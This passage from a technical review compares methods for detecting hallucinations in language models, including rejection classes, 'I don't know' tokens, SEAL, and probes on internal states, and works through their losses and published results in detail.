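When the article states the sum and q is 0.97, r must exceed 0.49 to count as a rejection. When twenty amounts are equally likely and q is 0.05, r must exceed only 0.048. An r of 0.3 is therefore a rejection in the second case but not in the first. Because the result also depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over words, the test is less informative about r alone, which the decoding penalty uses. It also gives only one recall and one false positive rate for each trained model, whereas the values of r would have given a full curve and an AUC.

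A smaller uncertainty is where the marker has to appear. In the paper's illustration of the test, the marker comes directly after "awarded". But when the same method summarised the Manchester article, it wrote the pound sign first and rejected the next token. Cao and colleagues don't explain how they classified such outputs. If they looked only at the first token of each entity, they would have missed some rejections of amounts.

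Because the test covers only entities, it misses errors and false alarms elsewhere in the text. The model's score would not change if it failed to reject "remanded in custody" or if it rejected a supported verb. False alarms outside entities are probably rare, since training applied the rejection loss only at entities and did not reward rejection elsewhere. Missed errors are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to find unsupported words of every kind, and results on the 835 entities can't show how serious it is.

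The effect of removing contradictions of the source is easier to bound. They make up 1.9% of XENT's entities, so about 16 would belong in this test set. If the model had rejected all 16, recall for false content would be 120/150, or 80%, and precision would be 53%. If it had rejected none, recall would be 104/150, or 69%, with precision unchanged. The second case seems closer to the truth, because "Swansea" is in the article about the power station, and having the word in the input may make it easy for a model to predict.

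The most important omission is an entropy baseline. In the ideal case the rejection probability depends only on entropy, so a natural control would use the same model, or ordinary BART, and flag the positions where its entropy over words is highest. With the threshold set to flag 15% of factual entities, its recall could be compared with the 77.6%. A recall of 75% would mean that the rejection class adds little as a detector, while 50% would suggest that the model had learned something in training beyond its own uncertainty. The materials for this test existed, since Cao and colleagues had plotted recall against the false positive rate for ordinary left-to-right probability on XENT in their 2021 paper.

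### A classifier trained on the labels

That 2021 paper also introduced EntFA, which classifies entities after the summary is complete. Its features are the entity's probability given the summary text on both sides of it, computed with and without the article, and whether the entity appears in the article. To classify a new entity, EntFA finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar features and takes the majority label. It has one version for unsupported content and another for non-factual content.

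The table compares it with the rejection class and with two simple rules from the same paper. The overlap rule flags every entity missing from the article. The probability rule flags a missing entity only if its probability is lower with the article than without it. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the flagged and unflagged classes. The figures for the rejection class and for flagging nothing follow from the counts above.

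| Detector | Non-factual: accuracy | Non-factual: macro F1 | Unsupported: accuracy | Unsupported: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 84.0% | 45.6 | 69.8% | 41.1 |
| Overlap rule | 81.3% | 74.2 | 92.9% | 91.7 |
| Probability rule | 84.5% | 57.8 | 74.2% | 55.0 |
| Rejection class, α = 1 | 83.7% | 75.1 | 76.8% | 71.0 |
| Rejection class, α = 2 | 89.2% | 80.4 | not known | not known |
| EntFA | 91.0% | 81.8 | 93.1% | 91.9 |

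At α = 1 the rejection class is barely better at finding non-factual entities than checking whether each one appears in the article. At α = 2 it comes close to EntFA, which is impressive given what EntFA has to work with. EntFA learns from labelled entities, and it sees the entity itself and the words after it. The rejection class needs no human labels and has to decide before the entity exists. (Anyone who picked α = 2 because of these figures would, however, be choosing it on the test labels.)

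EntFA is far ahead on unsupported content, but most of its lead comes from the overlap feature. Without that feature, its macro F1 falls from 91.9 to 74.8, not much above the rejection class's 71.0. Removing contradictions such as "Swansea" also makes any method that relies on overlap look better than it is. For non-factual content, the most useful feature is the probability given the article. Macro F1 falls from 81.8 to 70.3 without that feature, and to 77.2 without the overlap feature.

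The two papers probably didn't test on the same entities, although both used XENT. EntFA's accuracy on unsupported content is 93.09% and the overlap rule's is 92.93%. The gap of 0.16 points matches one entity in a set of 608, but no whole number of entities in a set of 835, where one entity is 0.12 points and two are 0.24. The paper's other four XENT accuracies also fit 608 entities, and several are impossible with 835. A difference of one or two points between EntFA and the rejection class therefore means very little.

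Cao and colleagues also ran EntFA with all three labels, classifying each entity using all the others. Their percentages match a set of 707 entities, of which 499 were supported, 119 were factual hallucinations and 89 were non-factual. EntFA called 70 entities non-factual and was right about 50, for a precision of 71% and a recall of 56%. It classified 236 entities as unsupported, meaning either factual hallucinations or non-factual, and 198 of them were unsupported, for a precision of 84% and a recall of 95%.

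EntFA misses more non-factual content than the rejection class but has a lower false positive rate, 3.2% (20/618) compared with 6.8% for the rejection class at α = 2. Most of EntFA's misses are probably non-factual entities that it labeled as factual hallucinations, since it labeled only ten unsupported entities, factual or non-factual, as supported.

A direct comparison would take little work. Cao, Dong and Cheung released EntFA code that names separate training and test files of labelled entities, and the rejection code from Cao and colleagues includes the full training command. Running both detectors and an entropy baseline on the same file would answer most of these questions.

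### Later tests on the same summaries

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine labelled datasets into a benchmark for detectors, AggreFact, which includes 239 summaries from XENT's test set. Each detector judges whole summaries and is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones. Guessing gives 50%. On the XENT summaries, nine detectors scored between 49% and 72%, and the best was DAE, the classifier trained on errors that people had marked. Four ways of prompting ChatGPT scored between 50% and 64%.

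The rejection class was not among the nine, and nobody seems to have re-tested it on XENT since. A rough calculation suggests how it might score. It assumes that a summary has three or four entities, that the model rejects each independently at the α = 1 rates, and that any rejection marks the whole summary as faulty. A summary with no non-factual entities would be wrongly marked faulty 39% to 48% of the time, and a summary with exactly one would be marked faulty 84% to 86% of the time. Balanced accuracy would be 69% to 73%, about the same as DAE's, or 75% to 77% with α = 2. The real figures could be lower, because AggreFact's labels may count factual hallucinations as errors, and the model accepts most of those.

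Newer detectors have not done much better on this kind of text. XENT supplies 239 of the 558 test summaries in AggreFact's collection from recent XSum models. On that collection, *FIZZ* (2024) reports 69.6% for AlignScore, a later detector, and 70.2% for DAE. Gaps this small are hard to interpret. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) describes a manual check of AggreFact cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the label, and concludes that at least 6% of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

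## Training general language models with an "I don't know" token

*I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) added an "I don't know" (IDK) token to the vocabulary of several general language models and trained them to assign probability to it where their predictions are wrong. BART always had an article to summarise, so its rejection class could respond to words that the article didn't support. General language models often generate text without a source text, so their uncertainty has to reflect what they did or didn't learn in training.

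IDK-tuning continues a model's original training. The model predicts each next token in text from the Pile, a large public collection. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Mistral-7B, the largest model tuned in the paper, was trained on one billion tokens.

### Moving part of the target

In ordinary training, the token that comes next in the text has a target probability of 1 and every other token has a target of 0. IDK-tuning changes the target according to the model's own prediction:

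1. If the correct token already has the highest probability, the target stays the same. The loss gains a penalty of −log(1 − r), where r is the probability of the IDK token, so doubting a correct prediction has a cost.
2. If another token has a higher probability, part of the target moves to the IDK token. The share is c × (1 − p/p_max), the same formula as in the question-answering method SEAL, where p and p_max are the probabilities of the correct token and the top token. Cohen and colleagues set the cap c at one half.

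Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the top token has 0.6. The share of the target moved to the "I don't know" token is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.6), or about 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for the correct token. If the correct token has 0.4 and the top token has 0.5, the share is only 0.10.

When the IDK token's share of the target is capped at one half, the correct token's share is always at least as large. The model can still learn to prefer the IDK token, because it is the same token in every example while the correct token varies. For example, a model might be unable to predict the birthplaces of 100 obscure people, 20 of whom were born in London and the rest in 80 different towns. It gives London a probability of 0.20 and each town 0.01. The IDK token gets nearly half of the target for the 80 people born outside London, which averages 0.38 over all 100, while London averages 0.20.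 With these targets and the penalty, the loss is lowest when the IDK token has a probability of about 0.32 and London has 0.22, so the model declines to answer.

If 40 of the 100 people were born in London, the figures would be 0.21 for the IDK token and 0.45 for London, so the model would answer "London". In cases like this, the model switches from the IDK token to its best guess when that guess's accuracy passes a threshold somewhere between a quarter and a third.

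### Differences from the summariser's loss

| | Rejection loss (Cao and colleagues) | IDK-tuning (Cohen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers doubt | The correct token is hard to predict | Another token has a higher probability |
| What doubt costs | A penalty wherever the loss applies | A penalty only where the prediction is correct |
| Where it applies | Entities | Every token |
| Source document | Yes | No |

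The summariser's loss and IDK-tuning can treat the same prediction in opposite ways. If two names have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats, which is too low for the summariser's loss to favour any rejection at its usual setting. IDK-tuning, however, moves 17% of the target probability to the "I don't know" token whenever the less likely name is correct. With twenty equally likely amounts, the summariser's loss favours rejection, while IDK-tuning, like SEAL, moves nothing at first.

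The IDK token is also trained without a source document, so it is better suited to finding non-factual text than unsupported text. A model that has learned Mr Juncker's first name should put little probability on the IDK token before "Jean-Claude", whether or not the source article mentions the name.

Applying the loss to every token brings back the problem of harmless uncertainty about wording. Cohen and colleagues suggest that future work restrict the loss to tokens such as named entities, as Cao and colleagues had already done for summaries.

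### Three other ways to decline

Cohen and colleagues compared IDK-tuning with three methods that leave the model unchanged. The simplest is a confidence threshold, where the model declines to answer if the first token of its answer has too low a probability. They chose the threshold on separate development data.

The second method is self-evaluation, also called P(True). The model completes a sentence and is then asked in a new prompt whether the sentence is true. Any reply other than "true" counts as declining to answer. This is a hard test for the version of Mistral-7B used here, which was not trained to follow instructions.

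The third is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced to separate doubt about meaning from doubt about wording. The model answers the same question several times, and answers with the same meaning go into one cluster. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual way to do this, with a second model that checks whether the answers imply each other. The entropy is then

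SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the total probability of the answers in cluster C. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would add to the same cluster, so varied phrasing doesn't raise the entropy.

The baseline that Cohen and colleagues call semantic entropy clusters the answers by their numerical representations and declines unless one cluster contains more than half of them. It doesn't calculate the entropy, and the two methods can disagree. If ten answers split five to five, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the majority rule declines. If six agree and the other four all differ, the majority rule accepts the answer even though the entropy is higher, at 1.23 nats.

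### Results on short answers

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each TriviaQA and PopQA question into an unfinished sentence, such as "Michael Jackson was born in", for the model to complete. In their results, precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Elsewhere these terms describe a detector's flags. The number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions can be calculated from their precision and recall.

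| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | Wrong per 1,000 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | Wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 52.0% | 52.0% | 480 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 645 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4% | 41.1% | 173 | 64.6% | 20.6% | 113 |
| Self-evaluation | 58.8% | 47.5% | 333 | 40.3% | 29.0% | 430 |
| "Semantic entropy" (majority rule) | 68.5% | 52.5% | 241 | 68.7% | 20.4% | 93 |
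| IDK-tuning | 72.5% | 52.0% | 197 | 78.1% | 20.5% | 57 |

On TriviaQA, the tuned model gave 59% fewer wrong answers with no loss of recall. It declined to answer 283 of every 1,000 questions, so either it declined almost only questions the original model got wrong, or it lost some correct answers but gained others. New knowledge from the Pile is unlikely to explain the result, because training on the same text with the ordinary loss left accuracy at 52.2%.

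On PopQA, the tuned model declined 738 questions in 1,000. It gave 588 fewer wrong answers than the original but also 150 fewer correct ones, or about one correct answer lost for every four errors avoided. F1 fell from 35.5% to 32.5%. If the answers to the other questions stayed the same, the original model answered about 20% of the declined questions correctly. This fits the birthplace calculation, in which the model declines even though its best guess is sometimes right. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much harm, which is not the case in a quiz.

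IDK-tuning beats the majority rule in F1 by only 1.2 points on TriviaQA, 1.0 on PopQA, and between 0.3 and 1.7 on three other sets of facts. Cohen and colleagues tuned each model once and give no error bars, so another run might reverse the smallest of these gaps. F1 understates the difference on PopQA, where the two methods have almost the same recall but IDK-tuning gives 57 wrong answers per 1,000 and the majority rule gives 93.

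A proper semantic entropy score with a tuned threshold, or a better confidence score, might have done better than the majority rule. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measured how concentrated the probabilities are at the first meaningful token of an answer. On the same two question sets, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this measure matched or slightly beat agreement among repeated answers. It needs one answer per question instead of eleven. IDK-tuning also needs only one, but it requires a long training run first.

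A model can also make the same mistake every time it repeats an answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that all the samples fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of hallucinated responses, depending on the dataset. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases. IDK-tuning could in principle help, since a confident wrong prediction during training moves almost half of the target to the IDK token.

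### Collapse in the smallest models

Cohen and colleagues also tuned models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Recall and F1 rose steadily with size, but training broke down in the two smallest models (70 million and 160 million parameters). At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. Both models partly recovered but remained worse than before tuning.

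The cause seems to be numerical. The new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the resulting updates very large. The models' predictions then spread out almost evenly over the vocabulary. The cap and the penalty prevent a different kind of collapse, in which a model learns to answer "I don't know" to nearly everything.

Small size alone doesn't make the method fail. BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model with about 110 million parameters, trained without collapsing. On one set of facts, its precision rose from 23.0% to 78.1%, while its recall fell from 23.0% to 15.9%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting value for the new token might fix the small Pythia models.

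### From short answers to long text

These tests measure whether a short answer matches a reference. Each sentence stops just before the missing fact, so the model has one obvious place to express doubt. In a long answer, the model also has to find the doubtful passages without flagging the rest. Evaluators can test both abilities with human-annotated spans, because the annotations label correct words as well as faulty ones.

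Matching outputs against reference answers is also a rough way to measure error. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the tuned Mistral-7B's incorrect outputs and found that 16% were abstentions in ordinary words, such as "unknown". Counting these as false statements slightly overstates how often the model is wrong.

They did test longer text, but only to check that tuning hadn't damaged the model's writing. On three summarisation datasets, the overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points. They ignored the IDK token in this test because the model was likely to produce it at some point in a long text. The test therefore can't show whether the token would have appeared at errors or at harmless choices of wording.

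Huang and colleagues came closer to a token-level test with SEAL. They took 500 PopQA questions, half of which the original model could answer, and turned them into unfinished sentences. The rejection marker had a probability below 0.1 in 75.2% of cases with known facts, and was among the model's top three predictions in 77.8% of cases with unknown facts. This is good evidence that the marker responds to missing knowledge, but again only at the position where the answer begins.

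Huang and colleagues also measured the share of facts in long biographies that Wikipedia supported. It was 33.1% for Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning, 25.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.8% with SEAL. Without SEAL's special search it was 27.4%, so its training accounts for about half of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. These scores don't measure whether the marker's probability was high at the remaining errors.

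SEAL's gains may not carry over to other settings. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, used SEAL to train three models on chat data. They kept SEAL's penalty but not its beam search, and gave the models retrieved passages for the factual questions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SEAL raised the average factual score by 2.1 points on one model, lowered it by 1.1 on another and hardly changed it on the third.

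### Signals for whole answers

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) use one special token for the whole answer, putting "refuse" or "respond" at the start of every training response. A user can then set how probable the refusal token must be before the model refuses, without retraining the model. Because the token comes before the answer, it reflects the request rather than particular words in the answer. It also covers requests that a model should refuse for reasons other than lack of knowledge, such as safety.

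*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* puts the token after the answer. The model learns to add a "confident" token to its correct answers and an "unconfident" token to its wrong ones. The score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. Because the token comes last, it can reflect what the model wrote, like a probe on a finished word. The tests covered multiple-choice questions and maths problems, and each answer received one score.

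*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also found that a marker at the end worked better than one at the beginning. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, 92.1% of the marked answers were wrong, and the model marked 11.4% of its correct answers. About 70% of all its answers were wrong, which made high precision easier to reach than with a stronger model. These figures imply that the model marked about 56% of its wrong answers.

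| Method | Position of the signal | What the tests scored |
|---|---|---|
| IDK-tuning (Cohen and colleagues) | Any token | Short answers |
| SEAL (Huang and colleagues) | Any token | The first token of short answers, whole short answers, and facts in long answers |
| Refusal tokens (Jain and colleagues) | Before the response | Whole responses |
| *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* | After the answer | Whole answers |
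| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | After the answer | Whole answers |

Some recent training methods work on parts of an answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to give a confidence for each factual claim in a long response. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) trains models to leave out the parts they can't reliably produce. Claims are a more natural unit than tokens for checking facts, but a low confidence score for "she was born in Leeds in 1962" doesn't show whether the place or the year is doubtful.

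IDK-tuning may also help people who don't use the IDK token. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that after IDK-tuning, a model's internal states predicted more accurately whether its answers were correct.

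## Reading doubt from a model's internal states

Rejection classes and "I don't know" tokens let a model express doubt in its output. A probe instead estimates doubt from the internal values the model already computes to generate each token. It can score each token as the model writes it, without changing the model.

### How a probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the token and everything before it. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each of its hidden states has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe takes the hidden state from one layer and turns it into a score:

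pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w · hᵢ multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights were 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, with b = −1. The total would be 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1 = 1, and the score would be 0.73.

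To train a probe, researchers run the model over labelled text, save the hidden states, and adjust w and b to lower the loss, which is −ln p for a hallucinated token and −ln(1 − p) for a sound one. A linear probe is too simple to check facts, so it can only pick up a distinction already present in the hidden states.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, an early study of probes for unsupported text, trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-2-13B and found the strongest signal around layers 10 to 20 of 40. Obeso and colleagues attached their probes much later, at 95% of the model's depth.

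### Training on invented entities

Obeso and colleagues wanted to detect false names, dates and citations in long answers, where no source document settles what is right. They collected answers to prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two both counted as hallucinated, much as unverifiable entities counted as non-factual in XENT. Labelling one answer cost about $0.70. (A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.)

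The marked spans are often longer than the error, so training every token in a false span to score high would teach the probe to flag sound words. The loss therefore has two parts:

(1 − ω) · Σ aᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ ℓ(yₛ, highest p in s)

The function ℓ is the ordinary loss, −ln p or −ln(1 − p) depending on the label y. The first sum covers every token, with a weight aᵢ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity span s.

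Suppose a probe gives the tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, with the 0.9 on the final "02". The table shows the two kinds of loss without the weights.

| Label of the span | Sum of token losses | Loss on the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 6.32 | 0.11 |
| Supported | 2.74 | 2.30 |

If the date is wrong, the token losses penalise the probe heavily for its low scores on "born" and "in", while the span loss is small. If the date is right, the span loss pushes the 0.9 score down. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each span. By the end, the loss no longer covers text outside the marked entities, so nothing discourages false alarms there.

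### Adapters and their side effects

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers below the probe. Adapters can reshape the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect, but they also change what the model writes. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted model and the original:

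D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the original and adapted models' probabilities for each possible next token. D is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often another model preferred the adapted model's responses to the original's, and MMLU is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | AUC on long answers | Win rate | MMLU |
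|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no adapters | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no limit | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, weak penalty on next-token prediction | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

A strong enough KL penalty keeps nearly all of the gain in detection without measurable damage to the model. However, most of the paper's experiments used the weak penalty in the third row, and using those adapters while the model writes would make its text noticeably worse. The small difference in AUC suggests that the stronger penalty would change the detection results little.

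### Long answers and short ones

The next table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains broad factual questions, HealthBench contains medical questions that were not in the training data, and TriviaQA contains questions with short answers. Perplexity here is one divided by the probability of the token. Obeso and colleagues measured semantic entropy in long answers by having the model continue the text ten times from just before each entity and comparing the meanings of the continuations. Each cell gives the AUC, then recall at a 10% false positive rate.

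| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71, 30% | 0.64, 24% | 0.81, 50% |
| Entropy | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% | 0.84, 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% |

On long answers, the linear probe finds more than twice as many hallucinated entities as entropy does, and it does equally well on the unfamiliar medical questions. Its advantage on short answers is less consistent. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, entropy has a higher AUC on TriviaQA than the linear probe (0.94 vs. 0.92), although the probe with adapters beats both.

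Asking the model whether its sentence contained a hallucination gave an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the model to answer that question helped only slightly. This is odd because a probe can detect hallucinations from the same model's internal states. The most likely explanation is that a model learns less from one yes-or-no label per sentence than from a label on every token.

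Hallucinations are easier to detect in short answers partly because the answer comes immediately, so high entropy usually reflects uncertainty about the fact rather than about what to mention next. On TriviaQA, the detector also has only one span to score, and a reference answer shows whether that span is correct.

The choice of test questions made TriviaQA easier still. Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. A question the model gets right half the time would pass this filter only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The filter therefore removes most cases of partial knowledge, which are probably the hardest to detect.

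Probes trained on short answers transfer poorly to long ones. On LongFact, probes trained only on TriviaQA had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. The poorer transfer from short answers is unfortunate because they are much easier to label.

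### Stopping an answer midway

A probe that runs during generation can also stop the model mid-answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using adapters with the strong KL penalty. If any token scored above 0.5, the system abandoned the answer and said it didn't know. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Per 1,000 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
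|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 761 | 191 |
| Correct | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong | 549 | 95 |
| Share of attempts that are correct | 27.9% | 50.4% |

The probe stopped 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Across the five models in the trial, it blocked between 46% and 71% of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too high for practical use, which seems right for a general assistant. Someone who would otherwise have to check every answer might still accept it, because the Llama probe removed about four wrong answers for each correct one. IDK-tuning achieved about the same ratio on PopQA, though with different models and questions.

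These results are much worse than the TriviaQA figures suggest. On TriviaQA, the probe caught 95% of wrong answers while flagging 10% of correct ones. The SimpleQA test did not filter out questions that the model half knew. Its stopping rule is also stricter than the TriviaQA test, because a high score on any word ends the answer, even if the word is outside the entities that training focused on. A higher threshold would save more correct answers but let more wrong ones through.

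### Whose doubt does a probe detect?

A probe on the model that wrote the text could be detecting that model's uncertainty, or cues in the text that any broadly trained model could detect. To separate these, Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters on five models and ran each one on text from the other four. The second model has the text but not the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Even so, AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text from the probe's own model.

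*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* found something similar in 2023. It trained probes on the internal states of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as each processed responses written by the 13-billion-parameter version. Probes on all three models did equally well at picking out responses with unsupported content. That result is less surprising than Obeso's, because the source document was in the prompt and each model could compare the response with it. In Obeso's tests, the second model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

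Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture general signs of factuality. Their results on model size fit this view, since larger detectors did better regardless of which model wrote the text. However, larger models also had more adapter weights to train, which may explain part of the gain. The probes also worked on maths problems, which contain no entities to check. When each solution was scored by its highest-scoring token, the linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for entropy.

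However, a probe can transfer between models without recognising falsehood. Language models learn from similar text, so a person who appears rarely in one model's training data probably appears rarely in another's. The first model is more likely to make errors about such people, and a probe on the second model could predict those errors by detecting only that the person is unfamiliar. The probes did about equally well within each type of entity, such as dates, people and organisations, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they learned which types are most often false. Researchers could test whether a probe tracks familiarity by using true statements about obscure people and false statements about famous ones. If it does, it would flag the true statements and miss the false ones.

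Obeso and colleagues cite two groups, Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues, that found features (directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to something identifiable) for whether the model knows an entity. These features influence whether the model attempts an answer or declines. This suggests that the model uses the information, whereas a probe's AUC can only show that the information is present in the hidden states.

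A model may also recognise an entity without knowing the relevant fact about it. For example, it may recognise a footballer's name but have to guess where he was born. If a "known entity" feature leads the model to answer, it will guess, and a probe that relies on the same feature will miss the error. Itkin cites related work by Cheang and colleagues, which found that internal states no longer separated true from false output when a model had partial knowledge of the subject.

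Obeso and colleagues also saw signs that detection training can change what a model writes, including whether it admits doubt. An adapted Llama-3.1-8B described two studies of collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. The original model had supplied full citations. The examples were selected and came from adapters with little restriction, so they don't show how often this change occurs.

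### Results on human marks

Labels produced by a model may share some errors with the detectors trained on them, so tests on human labels deserve separate treatment. In the human-labeled datasets here, the writer always has a source document or facts to use, so the labels mainly mark unsupported text.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* covers news summaries, conversation replies based on a given sentence, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. The table gives F1 for spans, with partial credit for overlap. The best probe combines probes from every layer and uses the states of earlier tokens. The last row shows how well one annotator's marks match another's.

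| Detector | Summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags at the best rate | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Best probe | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Second annotator | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

On conversation replies, the best probe does about as well as a second person, but random flags do nearly as well. The summaries are a better test, and on them the probe scores well below the human score.

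These probes worked equally well on models of different sizes but did not transfer well between tasks. A probe trained on summaries had an F1 of 0.60 at identifying conversation replies with unsupported content, compared with 0.88 for a probe trained on conversation. Because 64% of the replies contained such content, flagging every reply would have scored 0.78. Probes trained on planted errors also did poorly on the model's own errors, with an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.94 on other planted errors. Obeso's probes did much better on new subjects, perhaps because they were trained on many more subjects.

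*CORTEX* uses a second model to detect unsupported text in answers based on retrieved documents. The second model processes each answer twice, with the documents and without them. The detector then takes the difference between the two hidden states of each token:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

CORTEX relies on the documents affecting a supported token more, or more coherently, than an invented one. This can fail when an answer refers back to a fact it took from the documents, because the later token depends on the earlier part of the answer as much as on the documents. CORTEX therefore adds a second input, which is the documents' effect on the current token minus their effect on the earlier tokens it draws on. A small neural network scores each token from both inputs. A final step smooths the scores, because annotators usually mark several tokens in a row.

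The table shows results on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where people marked the hallucinated spans. The second model is Qwen3-8B. The sparse-feature detector splits hidden states into many separate features and selects those most related to hallucination.

| Detector | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token improbability | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Probe on ordinary hidden states | 0.88 | 0.42 |
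| Sparse-feature detector | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| CORTEX, difference only | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| CORTEX with earlier tokens subtracted | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| CORTEX with smoothing | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The ordinary probe already does well, so most of the useful information is available without a second pass. Smoothing provides the largest single gain in AUC, but any detector could use it, and only CORTEX does in the main comparison. Without smoothing, CORTEX leads the sparse-feature detector by 0.01 in AUC and 0.08 in average precision.

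Smoothing can also hide real errors. CORTEX sets the chance that the label changes from one token to the next at 0.7%. With this setting, if one token scores 0.9 in a long run of tokens that score 0.05, smoothing lowers that score to about 0.0005. This removes an isolated false alarm, but at an ordinary threshold it would also hide the "87" in a bridge's incorrect date.

### Detection without internal states

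Itkin's detector computes 33 features for each word without using the internal states of the model that wrote the text. The features are based on overlap with the source, a separate model's prediction of whether the source implies the sentence, and the word's improbability under a small language model. A recurrent network then processes the features in both directions, so evidence about one word can affect the scores of its neighbours.

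On all three RAGTruth tasks, the best single feature had an AUC of 0.64, a simple classifier that used all 33 features for one word at a time reached 0.73, and the recurrent network reached 0.84. When Itkin trained and tested the network on words in shuffled order, its AUC fell to 0.79, so word order accounts for nearly half of the gain over the simple classifier. The choice of features mattered less, since in a single run the network reached 0.83 with text features alone and 0.85 with all features.

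This AUC can't be compared directly with CORTEX's 0.94, because CORTEX used only the question-answering task. Itkin's study includes a more useful comparison, on responses from open models. The external features alone gave an AUC of 0.82. Features based on attention, meaning how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, gave 0.84 when taken from a second model, Qwen3-14B. Both sets together gave 0.87. Adding internal signals therefore raised the AUC by about 0.05, even though they came from a model that hadn't written the text.

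The external detector was less good at finding exact boundaries. Its F1 for whole spans was 0.39, compared with 0.59 for LettuceDetect, a text classifier about 3,000 times as large that also needs no access to the model that wrote the text. Itkin's detector kept most of its accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. When he left each of the six writing models out of training in turn and tested on its responses, the average AUC was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.78, for GPT-4.

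### Results on model labels

TokenHD also works without the internal states of the model that wrote the text, but its labels come from models. Min and colleagues had four models mark the errors in solutions to maths problems. They took a weighted average of the marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with stronger labellers on a separate set, and trained Qwen3 models on the result. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels, so TokenHD may partly learn how strong models mark errors.

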